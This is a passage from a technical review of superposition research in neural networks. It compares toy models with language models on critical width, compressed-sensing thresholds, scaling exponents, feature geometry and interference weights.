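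The transition disappears when feature frequencies are strongly unequal. Guo and colleagues could test this only with an average of one active feature per input, since otherwise the most frequent feature would need a probability above 1. The division into stored and dropped features remained clear up to ε of about 1. At ε = 2 the lengths varied continuously even in narrow networks, and the features no longer fell into two groups. Applying the critical width to real data therefore requires knowing how unequal its feature frequencies are.

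Guo and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their study. They assume that every feature is a direction, and they draw fresh random data at every training step, so their results don't cover learning from a finite dataset. They allow features to be correlated only through the number that are active at once, and they don't test other architectures or loss functions. They still expect similar transitions in other networks, because their argument needs only sparse features, a limited width and a nonlinearity. This is an argument from common features, of the kind that Lange would accept, but it doesn't show that everything else about the networks is irrelevant.

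### Proofs for features that are on or off

A simpler task allows proofs in place of approximations. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every feature is either 0 or 1, and requires only that the toy model's readout be positive for exactly the active features. The readout does not have to give the right strengths, although one version of the theorem also bounds the error in them.

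Their main result for random inputs is that the readout succeeds with high probability if p is below a limit that depends on only three properties of the table W: the shortest length of any direction, the largest overlap between two directions, and the table's largest stretching factor. Two tables with the same values for these properties have the same guarantee, even if their patterns are very different. If the directions have length 1, are spread evenly over the space, and never overlap much, the number of active features can be of order m/log n. The required width is then proportional to the number of active features times log n, much as in the formula for the critical width.

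The constants are far apart, though. With 10,000 features, 50 of them active on average, and a requirement that all 10,000 on–off states be right in at least 99% of inputs, the theorem guarantees success only above a width of roughly 6,700, even if the overlaps are as small as the Welch bound permits. A smaller width may work, since proofs of this kind usually don't give sharp constants. This requirement is also stricter than requiring that storing a feature lower the average loss.

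If the readout has to succeed for every combination of k features, the order of magnitude of the largest workable k also changes, to about √m. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for this case. For each feature, the k largest positive overlaps with other features plus the sizes of the k − 1 largest negative ones must total less than the squared length of the feature's direction.

In a pentagon of arrows of length 1, each arrow has overlaps of 0.31 with two of the others and −0.81 with the other two. For k = 1 the test's total is 0.31, which is below 1, so the readout can always identify a single active feature. For k = 2 the total is 0.31 + 0.31 + 0.81 = 1.43, so the readout must fail for some pair of features, as it did for the pair 144 degrees apart.

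A larger example shows how unusual the worst cases are. Ivanitskiy and colleagues arranged 50 features in 25 dimensions so that every pair overlaps by the same amount, apart from the sign. Their formula guarantees a correct readout for any combination of up to three active features, but the readout also correctly identifies all six active features in the input they plot.

### A proven case: compressed sensing

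Compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, deals with a problem close to the toy model's. The task is to recover x, a list of n numbers of which only k are nonzero, from the table W and the m numbers in h = Wx. Of all the lists that would produce the same h, the standard decoder picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This is a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve reliably. The decoder weighs all n features jointly, whereas the toy model reads each one separately.

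The width a model needs depends heavily on the decoder. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features, while sparse optimization needs a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. They add that bounds that seem to contradict each other often assume different decoders, feature values or permitted errors.

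Researchers also use compressed sensing to justify extracting features from trained networks. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-step framework. The first step relies on results showing that networks trained for classification recover the underlying features up to a linear mixture. The second uses guarantees from compressed sensing for separating that mixture into sparse features. The third uses behavioural tests to assess whether people can interpret those features.

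Compressed sensing has its own sharp threshold. If the entries of W are independent Gaussians, recovery almost always fails when m is below a certain value and almost always succeeds above it, and the change becomes sharper as the problem grows. When k is small compared with n, the threshold is proportional to k log(n/k). For 50 positive values among 10,000, a hand calculation from the standard formula puts the threshold at about m = 307.

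| Requirement | Readout | Width for 50 active features among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing every feature gives the lowest loss | ReLU, trained W | 265 by the simplified formula; at most 350 in trained networks |
| Every on–off state is right in 99% of inputs | ReLU, fixed W | About 6,700 is sufficient |
| Every value is exactly right in almost all inputs | Convex optimization, random W | About 307 |

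In *Observed universality of phase transitions in high-dimensional geometry* (2009), David Donoho and Jared Tanner tested whether the threshold depends on the entries being Gaussian. They solved millions of recovery problems with other kinds of random table, including tables of random signs and random rows of Fourier and Hadamard matrices. The thresholds agreed closely with the Gaussian ones. Statistical tests found small differences between the kinds of table, but these shrank as the problems grew, so they claimed universality only for large problems.

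Mathematicians later proved much of what they had observed. Mohsen Bayati, Marc Lelarge and Andrea Montanari (2015), in *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms*, analysed an algorithm that solves the recovery problem step by step. They showed that for large tables with independent entries, its behaviour depends only on the mean and variance of the entries, provided extreme values are rare enough. From this they derived that the threshold is the same for a broad class of tables. Samet Oymak and Joel Tropp (2018), in *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction*, proved a more general result by replacing the entries with Gaussian ones in stages and bounding the change. Their result requires independent entries with mean zero, equal variance, a symmetric distribution, and slightly more than four finite moments.

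These theorems give the same result whether the entries of W are +1 and −1, mostly zero, or spread over a continuous range, just as the averages of coin tosses and waiting times approach the same bell curve. The sizes of the nonzero values in x don't matter either, because exact recovery by this decoder depends only on which values are nonzero and on their signs. The result does depend on n, m and k, on whether the decoder knows the signs in advance, on the entries of W being independent, and on the use of this particular decoder.

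A trained toy model violates the independence condition because its directions adjust to one another during training. This adjustment lowers their average overlap below the value for random directions and makes the interference lopsided. Under partial representation, thousands of columns of W are close to zero. The hand-built weights of Cowsik and colleagues aren't independent either, since they come from the rows of a Hadamard matrix. Donoho and Tanner's experiments included matrices of that kind, but the two theorems do not cover them.

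The readout is a second, more serious difference. A convex decoder recovers every value exactly once the width is above its threshold, while a ReLU readout always leaves some error. Storing every feature becomes worthwhile at the toy model's critical width, and the error keeps falling as 1/m beyond it. The critical width also changes with the distribution of strengths, while the compressed sensing threshold does not. The table gives 307 for one width and between 265 and 350 for the other, but this agreement is partly a coincidence of the chosen strengths, although both widths grow as the number of active features times a logarithm.

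The theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues comes closer to the toy model, because it uses the same readout and doesn't need independent weights. But it takes the table W as given and requires its overlaps to be small. Completing the argument would require a proof that training always produces such a table when the network is large and wide enough. Guo and colleagues measured overlaps at the Welch bound in networks whose directions must have equal lengths, and their derivation assumes that overlaps are also at the bound in ordinary trained networks.

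## Scaling exponents as a test of shared class

When a large toy model stores every feature, its loss falls in inverse proportion to its width. Language models also improve with size, along smooth power laws that researchers call neural scaling laws. For width, such a law has the form

L = C/m^a + L₀

where a is the scaling exponent, C is a coefficient, and L₀ is the loss that remains however wide the model is. A language model always has such a remainder, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. If a is 1, doubling the width halves the rest of the loss. If a is 1/3, doubling the width removes only 21% of it.

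Physicists put fluids in the Ising class partly because their exponents matched those of the Ising model. Jeff Gore, a physicist at MIT, and his co-workers have applied the same kind of test to toy models and language models.

### Weight decay as a control on superposition

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) keeps the toy model's equations but changes the data and the training. Most of its networks have 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, and the largest have 10,240 features and up to 1,024 dimensions. On average, one feature is active per input. The i-th most frequent feature is active with a probability proportional to i^(−α), so α (which Guo and colleagues called ε) measures how steeply the frequencies fall. At α = 1, the tenth most frequent feature is a tenth as common as the first.

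Liu and colleagues used weight decay to vary the amount of superposition without changing the data. Weight decay, a standard part of training, shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. In the toy model, it drives the directions of rare features to zero, because errors on those features are too infrequent to counteract the shrinking. Liu and colleagues also used negative weight decay, which pulls every direction towards length 1, so the network drops no features.

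They counted a feature as represented if its direction was longer than 1/2. The lengths clustered near 0 and 1, so the choice of cut-off hardly matters. With positive weight decay, a network of width m represents roughly its m most frequent features, which is weak superposition. With negative weight decay, it represents all the features with overlap, which is strong superposition. This pattern held for every α they tried, from 0 to 2.

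The control allows a comparison of networks that differ only in their degree of superposition, but the training rule then imposes strong superposition. Language models reach strong superposition without this control, and Liu and colleagues say that they did not study why.

### How the toy model's loss falls with width

Under weak superposition, the loss comes almost entirely from features the network ignores. If it stores the m most frequent features perfectly, the loss is proportional to the sum of the other features' frequencies. When α is greater than 1 and there are many more features than dimensions, this sum is proportional to m^(−(α−1)), so the scaling exponent is α − 1. For α = 1.2, the exponent is 0.2, and doubling the width removes only 13% of the loss. The measured exponents were close to α − 1 in the nine settings nearest to this ideal. Under weak superposition, the loss follows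 a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. It falls with the average squared overlap between directions, which scales as 1/m when features far outnumber the m dimensions. In the largest networks, Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.01 ± 0.05 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. Weak-superposition theory predicts 0.2 for the power law, so the degree of superposition affects the exponent far more than the data do here.

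The exponent changes again when feature frequencies fall off very steeply. At most about m²/2 directions can all have equally small overlaps with one another. Rarer features beyond that number crowd together, and their overlaps need not shrink as the width grows. The summed frequency of these crowded features is proportional to m^(−2(α−1)). Liu and colleagues measured exponents close to the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so the exponent rises above 1 once α passes 1.5, and at α = 2 the loss falls as 1/m².

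Liu and colleagues present this rule as an observation, because they could not solve the model. A further experiment shows that crowding cannot be the whole explanation. They trained networks with widths from 50 to 150 on 1,000 features, so that m²/2 always exceeded the number of features and none had to crowd. The exponent stayed near 1 for α below 1.5 and still rose for steeper frequency distributions, though less than the rule implies. They suggest that frequent features get more room as the width grows, so the overlaps that matter most fall faster than the average.

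The number of active features affects only the coefficient, not the power of m. Liu and colleagues found the loss roughly proportional to the activation density between 1 and about 7.5 active features per input. Guo and colleagues, who studied denser data, found it roughly proportional to the square of the density.

### Width and overlap in language models

Testing a language model in the same way requires a list of its features. Liu and colleagues used the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary as the features. The model's last layer, the language-model head, is a matrix with one row per token. The model multiplies this matrix by its final activations to get a score for each token, so each row is a direction for one token. There are many more rows than dimensions.

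Liu and colleagues examined four families of openly available models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No row in any head had a length near zero, so every token is represented, which is their criterion for strong superposition. The mean squared cosine between pairs of rows fell roughly as 1/m, though the values were so noisy that they did not fit a line. Token frequencies in million-token samples from four text collections followed a power law with α close to 1. In the toy model, this combination of strong superposition and moderately unequal frequencies gives a width exponent of 1.

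They computed the loss of every model on the same four collections and fitted all the losses together, with one exponent, one coefficient, and a separate constant L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of family and collection. This 18-parameter fit gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained in 2022 to study scaling, they combined two known relations. The loss falls with the number of parameters to the power 0.35 ± 0.02, and the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52 ± 0.03. Multiplying the powers gives a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

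The toy model minimises squared error, whereas a language model minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token. Liu and colleagues argue that this difference does not change the exponent. If the overlaps are small, one can expand the cross-entropy in powers of them, and the leading term that depends on width is a sum of squared overlaps. The calculation assumes that the final activations point exactly along the correct token's row, so it leaves out any error from the layers that produced them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that those layers add error in real models, and say they do not know how this error depends on depth.

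### A class with three exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, make the universality claim explicitly. In this position paper, they define a universality class as a set of fixed scaling exponents. Changing the data or the architecture within a class changes the coefficients but leaves the exponents alone. They hypothesize that current large language models form one such class, with the loss

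L = c_t/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_d/d + L₀

Here d is the depth in layers, and τ is the training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

Each term has its own explanation. The training-time term comes from softmax. To give one token nearly all the probability, a model must push its scores far apart, which shrinks the gradients that drive learning. Liu, Gore and two co-workers derived the exponent 1/3 from this effect in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), where "universal" means that the exponent is generic in an intermediate regime of training. Language models also use softmax inside attention. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) derives the same exponent there and argues that it does not depend on exactly how the loss is calculated from the softmax outputs.

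The depth term depends on how the layers combine. If each layer makes independent corrections, the errors average out and the loss falls as 1/d. If the layers instead approximate one smooth process in small steps, the loss falls as 1/d³. Liu and Gore cite evidence that language models fit the first case.

Only the width term relates to superposition. The toy model has no softmax and no stack of layers, so it could share at most one of the three exponents for the reason Liu and Gore give.

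Under their fitted coefficients for Chinchilla, a model with 2,048 dimensions and 32 layers would have an irreducible loss of about 1.79, plus 381/2,048 ≈ 0.19 from its limited width and 2.98/32 ≈ 0.09 from its limited depth. This ratio of 64 dimensions per layer minimizes the loss from limited size for any fixed number of parameters. Width and depth therefore each grow as the cube root of the number of parameters, and the loss from limited size falls as the inverse cube root. When the computing budget is also divided optimally between model size and training, the reducible loss falls only as the inverse sixth root of the budget, so halving it takes 64 times as much computation.

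### The fits and their weak points

Liu and Gore tested the formula on three families of models. The evidence is strongest for training time. They measured the loss of eight Pythia models at 13 points during training, fixed the exponent at 1/3, and gave each model its own final loss. The curves coincided once they subtracted these final losses. When they let the exponent vary for four of the models, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.37.

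Liu and Gore then estimated the width and depth terms from the final losses. They held the exponents at 1 and excluded the two smallest models, leaving six values from which to estimate c_m, c_d and L₀. They concede that the Pythia models span a limited range of sizes and that this part of the evidence is less conclusive.

The range of widths matters because L₀ is unknown. The six Pythia models have widths from 1,024 to 5,120, and over this range the fitted width term, 539/m, falls from 0.53 to 0.11. A hand calculation shows that a power law with exponent 0.7 and a lower L₀ can match this curve at both ends and differ from it by at most 0.024 in between. Telling the two exponents apart requires knowing the effect of depth on the loss to about that accuracy, and the fit estimates that effect from the same six numbers.

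Liu and Gore also fitted 235 losses that other researchers had reconstructed from the Chinchilla experiments, leaving out the ten runs with the least training data. With the exponents left free, they obtained 0.87 ± 0.06 for width, 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth and 0.34 ± 0.01 for the amount of data, which should scale like training time if a model sees each text only once. The depth estimate rules out an exponent of 3 but not 0.7. The width estimate is about two standard errors below 1.

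Liu and Gore removed the 80 highest of the 404 losses in the third family, Farseer. Its designers always increased width and depth in the same proportion, so the fit cannot separate their effects. It gives one exponent for model size, 0.30 ± 0.01, which is about three standard errors below the predicted 1/3. Liu and Gore call this "broadly consistent". That may be fair, since such fits ignore smaller correction terms, but in that case the stated errors understate the real uncertainty.

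The way they removed data also weakens the check with free exponents. For both Chinchilla and Farseer, they tried several cut-offs, kept the one that gave the smallest uncertainties in a fit with *fixed* exponents, and then freed the exponents on the same data. The check therefore used the data on which the proposed formula does best. Excluding barely trained models is reasonable, because the formula describes large, well-trained ones, but a cut-off chosen independently of the formula would make a fairer test.

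Another test uses the shape of the best model at each size. If width and depth have the same exponent, the best ratio of width to depth should not change with size, and the best depth should grow as the number of parameters to the power 1/3. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of 152 shapes at twelve parameter budgets between 0.3 and 50 million, and found that the best depth grew with the power 0.46. Since the number of parameters is roughly proportional to depth times the square of width, the best width grows with a power of about 0.27. In a formula with one width term and one depth term, these powers imply that the width exponent is about 1.7 times the depth exponent.

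This result doesn't refute Liu and Gore, whose formula is for large models. The models of Sun and colleagues read text one byte at a time, so they have only 256 possible tokens and little need for superposition among them. The amount of data per parameter also varied with the budget. But this is one of the few tests that don't rely on fitting L₀, and repeating it with larger models and a normal vocabulary would be informative.

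### Exponents inherited from the data

Most earlier theories trace scaling laws to power laws in the data. Some features, facts or skills are common and many are rare, and a network learns the common ones first. The remaining loss depends on how quickly the frequencies fall, so its exponent differs between kinds of data. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) analyzes a statistical model in which power laws in the data carry over into the loss, and shows that the loss levels off if the data's power law extends only over a finite range. Under weak superposition, the toy model's exponent, α − 1, also depends on how quickly the frequencies fall.

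*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós et al., 2026) applies this approach to real text, using two measurable properties of a text collection to predict how the loss falls as the training set grows. The first is that correlations between tokens weaken with the distance n between them, in proportion to n^(−β). The second is that the next token becomes more predictable with more context, and after n tokens of context, the uncertainty that further context could still remove shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ).

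A model can use a correlation only if the correlation stands out from random fluctuations, and in a collection of P tokens these are of order 1/√P. The longest usable distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). If β were 1, a hundred times more text would let the model make use of context ten times further back. Substituting this distance into the uncertainty gives

L − L₀ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The formula has no adjustable constants in its exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ as 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. According to Liu and Gore, the theory gives dataset exponents between 0.14 and 0.19. Doubling the data would then remove 9% to 12% of the reducible loss, compared with 21% for an exponent of 1/3.

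Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-type models from scratch and found good agreement with their theory in the range they could test, with consistent values of γ across architectures. Many details of the network are therefore irrelevant in their theory too, but the statistics of the text determine the exponent, whereas Liu and Gore expect most differences between texts to change only the coefficients. Cagnetta and colleagues do not expect their formula to hold for every network, because it assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach, which they think shallow networks would fail to do.

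Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts could be correct at different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its probability over many tokens, softmax is only mildly nonlinear, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, its predictions become sharp and the exponent becomes 1/3. Researchers can measure this sharpness directly from how widely the scores spread, so they don't have to infer a model's stage from its exponent, which would make the explanation circular. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* reports that the spread agrees with the theory in its own experiments. Liu and Gore list the conditions that separate the stages as an open question.

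Cagnetta and colleagues make no prediction about width, so the two theories do not conflict over it. Evidence for their formula would undermine the claim that language models have a fixed set of exponents, but it would not show that interference is unimportant.

### A toy model with the wrong time exponent

As with the sandpile models, a second exponent makes the test stricter, and for superposition it can come from training time. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this exponent in a relative of the toy model. Its four authors include Liu and Gore, and they are a different group from the one that studied polygons.

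The network is trained with a squared-error loss to multiply each of 1,024 features by its own fixed weight. A fixed random matrix compresses the features into K dimensions, a trainable K by K matrix acts on the result, and the transpose of the random matrix expands it again. A ReLU and a bias then produce the output.

With no compression, the network learns the features one after another, the most frequent first. If the feature frequencies fall as i^(−a) and the weights in the rule as i^(−b), the loss falls as a power of training time, with exponent (a + 2b − 1)/a. For a = 1.1 and b = 0, this exponent is 0.09. With compression to 128, 256 or 512 dimensions, the exponent rose to about 1 for all the values of a and b that Chen and colleagues tried. They attribute this uniformity to every compressed dimension mixing common and rare features, which makes the network learn them all at once. Making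 the compression table trainable hardly changed the exponents, which were 1.08, 0.99 and 0.99 for the three widths.

They do not know why the exponent is 1. A purely linear version of their network, which they could analyse, explains why all the features learn at the same rate, but the exponent appears only with the ReLU and the bias. An exponent of 1 is also not a distinctive sign of superposition, because their formula gives about 1 without any compression when the feature frequencies fall exponentially.

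The reducible loss of language models falls much more slowly during training than it would with an exponent of 1. When training lasts ten times longer, the loss falls to about 46% of its previous value with the exponent of 1/3 that fits Pythia, compared with 10% for an exponent of 1.

| Exponent | Toy models under strong superposition | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.89 to 1.01 for moderately unequal features; 1.30 in the model of Chen and colleagues | 0.91 in four open families; 0.87 in Chinchilla |
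| Training time | About 1 | 0.31 to 0.37 in Pythia |
| Depth | Not applicable | 0.97 in Chinchilla, with a large error |

By Liu and Gore's definition, a superposition model that trains with an exponent of 1 is not in the class of language models. They seem to accept this, since they cite Chen and colleagues' work as preliminary evidence that other classes exist. They would attribute the difference to the toy model's lack of softmax. If so, softmax is a relevant detail, at least for training time, and a toy model without it cannot stand in for a language model in that respect.

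The toy model and language models might still share a class in a narrower sense. Physicists distinguish exponents that describe a system in equilibrium from those that describe how it approaches equilibrium. Two versions of the Ising model can have the same β and still relax at different rates near the critical point, because their spins flip according to different rules. The width exponent describes the loss after training, so it could agree even though the time exponents differ. The claim of a shared class would then cover how the final loss depends on width, but not how training reaches that loss. Training a superposition model with softmax and cross-entropy could show whether both exponents can occur together.

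Chen and colleagues measured a width exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01 and call it closely aligned with the result of Liu and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues' rule gives 1 for the frequencies in this experiment, which have a steepness of 1.1. Much of the discrepancy may come from the small number of features, which was 1,024, with widths up to 512. At a width of 1,024 the network can undo the compression completely, so the loss should drop to zero, and it must fall faster than 1/m as the width m approaches that limit. With 1,024 features, the Welch bound on the average squared overlap itself falls with an average exponent of 1.24 between 32 and 512 dimensions. The 1/m law requires far more features than dimensions, and without them a fitted exponent can be well away from 1.

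### What a width exponent near 1 shows

An exponent of 1 is easy to obtain, because any quantity that depends smoothly on 1/m, with a nonzero first-order term, approaches its limit as 1/m when m is large. The three-dimensional Ising class is easier to recognise because its β of about 0.33 is more unusual. Liu and colleagues mention two other routes to a 1/m law. If many parameters perform the same task with independent errors, the errors average out. A network trained on a fixed dataset also approaches its limit as 1/m when it becomes very wide. Liu and colleagues argue that both routes apply to networks with more capacity than their data require, and that language models are in the opposite situation. If they are right, neither route explains the law in language models, but the exponent alone could not have shown this.

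If tokens are the features, the measurement rules out weak superposition, in which a language model stores only the most frequent ones. Token frequencies have α close to 1, so the exponent would then be close to 0, and extra width would hardly help. But a language model presumably represents many things besides single tokens, such as the language of a text or the topic of a paragraph, and nobody knows how their frequencies are distributed. If such features had α = 1.9, a network that stored them with weak superposition would also have an exponent of 0.9.

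Depth also complicates the comparison. In the families that Liu and colleagues studied, the number of parameters grows as roughly the 2.5th power of the width, so depth grows as about its square root. Their fit has no depth term, so it attributes the benefit of extra layers to width. If Liu and Gore's formula is right and width accounts for two thirds of the loss from limited size, a fit that ignores depth should give an exponent of about 0.83, because the other third falls only as the inverse square root of the width. The reported 0.91 ± 0.04 is two standard errors higher, so its closeness to 1 does not cleanly confirm the width law. The fit also assumes a single coefficient C for all four families. Liu and Gore later estimated the width coefficient at 539 ± 52 for Pythia and 381 ± 8 for Chinchilla, a difference larger than the stated errors, although they evaluated the two families on different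 texts.

The overlap measurements provide separate evidence, but only about the output layer. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the head and "do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network". Even for the head, the test is weak, because a head whose rows pointed in random directions would also pass, and the measurements are too noisy to show whether the trained heads do better. They confirm that interference of the right size exists, but not that it causes the loss.

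Shi and colleagues propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when someone alters the width or the feature statistics. Weight decay might supply another test, because toy models with stronger superposition have a lower loss at the same width. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be why methods that keep the rows of a language model's weight tables at length 1 work well, and they mention nGPT, which does so and trains faster. But nGPT also constrains the model's internal activations, so its success could have other causes. A more direct test would be to train language models of several widths with several strengths of weight decay, applied only to the head. If the toy model's account is correct, suppressing rare tokens should lower the width exponent towards α − 1, which is close to zero for tokens, by an amount that can be predicted from the measured lengths of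 the rows.

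## Differences between the toy model and language models that may matter

A matching width exponent would be stronger evidence for a shared class if the toy model's simplifications had no effect on which features a network stores. Researchers have undone several of these simplifications, mostly in small networks whose true features they still know. Some changes affect which features the network stores, others how it stores them.

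### Features that occur together

The toy model's features occur independently, so interference is always an error. In real text, a paragraph that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. If the directions for the two words overlap, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", and the higher reading is often correct. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) call this constructive interference in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*.

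One experiment kept the toy model's equations but used words as features. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text. The experimenters therefore still know every feature, but the correlations between features come from real language.

A smaller experiment with synthetic data shows the mechanism. It used twelve features with cyclic correlations, so each tended to occur with its neighbours, like months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the trained network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposed pairs, which the toy model also forms with independent features. With twelve, every feature had its own dimension.

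The circle works because the directions can be short. Twelve evenly spaced directions that reconstruct a two-dimensional pattern each have a squared length of 1/6, so an active feature contributes only a sixth of its own reconstructed value and the other active features contribute the rest. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires lengths near 1, so the squared lengths add up to about 12, compared with 2 for the circle. Weight decay therefore favours the circle. In the experiments on real text, clusters of related words were clearest in narrow networks, faded at a width of 800, and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

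Both kinds of storage can coexist in one network. At a width of 800, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. A word counted as recovered if the readout explained at least half of its variance, so the network apparently stored the other 5,400 words poorly or not at all. How well the network reconstructed "Beatles" depended on the context, so that word was neither simply stored nor simply dropped. When it was the only active word, the network hardly reconstructed it, but in real passages the network explained more than half of its variance, and the context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it.

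The arrangement of features also changes when some features never occur together. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal Anthropic note, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a toy model on two groups of 100 features, where features from different groups never occur together. Overlaps between the groups varied more than overlaps within a group, and some were very negative. This is expected because a negative overlap between two nonnegative features does harm only when both are active.

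The critical width comes from weighing the error of dropping a feature against the noise of storing it, and these results affect both. Constructive interference reduces the noise, and correlations reduce the error by letting a network estimate a dropped feature from the others. The formula of Guo and colleagues includes neither effect. The arrangement also changes at different widths for different groups of words. As Prieto and colleagues widened their network, the vectors for the months became perpendicular to one another while those for the first ten Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern.

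### Circles, maps and single directions

The toy model gives each feature one direction, whereas language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. The months also formed a circle in the word experiment, because January appears more often with February and December than with August. Correlated features are therefore enough to produce this kind of circle.

Other circles and maps appear without any correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, using the 1,000 most populous cities and showing each pair only once. A linear readout fitted to the network's representations of some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that carry the coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, and removing those directions reduced it to 22%.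 The network had learned two continuous quantities rather than a separate feature for each city. Anyone comparing the number of features with the network's width would have to know which kind they are counting.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, is continuous. If it were, a point between Monday and Tuesday should have a meaning, such as late on Monday. They moved the layer 2 activations around the circle at constant speed and measured how later layers and the output changed. Moving near a day changed these little, while moving through the gap between two days changed them a lot.

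Times of day did not fill the gaps between weekdays on the circle. Naming a clock time shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, and "very rainy", a phrase with no temporal meaning, caused shifts of similar size. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving along the circle barely changed the model's predicted hour, but moving in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. In tens of thousands of natural text excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations also clustered around the seven days. These results suggest seven separate features with regularly overlapping directions, which is closer to the toy model than a continuous circle would be. The flat regions also appeared in Mistral-7B, and less uniformly in GPT-2 XL.

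Weekdays may not be typical, since there are only seven. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere according to their positions in the night sky. It also recounts a case in which a model tracks the number of characters in a line along a curve, which attention heads twist to compare the count with the line's width. The model uses this curve for a calculation, so a toy model that only reproduces its input would not need to learn one.

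### Computing with fewer neurons than functions

A language model has to compute with the features it stores. For instance, a layer might compute whether a text is in German *and* the current word is "die". Shi and colleagues review proofs by Adler and Shavit (2024) that such computation needs a much wider layer than storage does. A layer of width m can store a number of on–off features that grows exponentially with m, provided that few are active at once. But suppose a network of fixed depth and numerical precision must be able to compute any selection from a large family of such combinations. It can then handle at most about m²/log m of them, up to an unknown constant. For a width of 4,096, m²/log m is about 2 million. The bound depends on the network being this flexible, so a network specialised for one task may need less width.

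Training a network to compute in superposition has proved difficult. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun and colleagues introduced a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute 100 functions, the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs, though they suspected it might differ from true computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), Bhagat and colleagues reported that the training task had accidentally mixed the inputs into the target outputs. Without this mixing, the network did no better than one that computed 50 of the functions and ignored the rest.

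In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and varied the loss. Each input was nonzero 2% of the time and lay between −1 and 1. When they trained with squared error, the network computed half of the 100 functions perfectly and dropped the other half. When they raised the error to the power 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8, it computed all of them about equally well. Higher powers give large errors more weight. For example, one error of 1 and four errors of 0.5 have the same total squared error, but the four smaller errors have a quarter of the total fourth-power error.

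With squared error and features this rare, the storage model can hold 100 features in 50 dimensions as 50 opposed pairs, with little interference. This fails in the computing network because its inputs can be negative, and a negative value of one input would look like a positive value of its partner. So changing the task from storage to computation made the network drop half the features instead of storing them all, and changing the loss reversed this. Language models minimise cross-entropy, and neither experiment shows which outcome that loss would favour.

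The solution that computes every function is simple. Each input activates five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the trained pattern with hand-designed ones and set the weights with only three adjustable numbers. The best of these networks had 1.12 times the trained network's loss, while one that computed only half of the functions had 28 times as much. Like the hand-built weights of Cowsik and colleagues, these results are good evidence that the exact pattern matters little. They cover a single layer, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would learn similar solutions.

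### Interference weights

Superposition also affects the connections between layers. One can calculate how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in another, but if both layers store features in superposition, many of these connections will exist only because feature directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly call these connections interference weights.

Interference weights are easy to identify in the toy model because each output should depend only on its own input, so every connection between two different features is interference. The note's first example has 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active 2% of the time. When Olah, Turner and Conerly trained it twice from different random starting points, the real connections were strongly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

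A language model has no such rule, because a connection between "December" and "Christmas" may be useful. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which reflects real relationships in the data. The size of a weight doesn't reliably separate the two kinds either. The note describes a one-layer language model in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, had real and interference weights of overlapping sizes. A more complicated toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions showed the same overlap.

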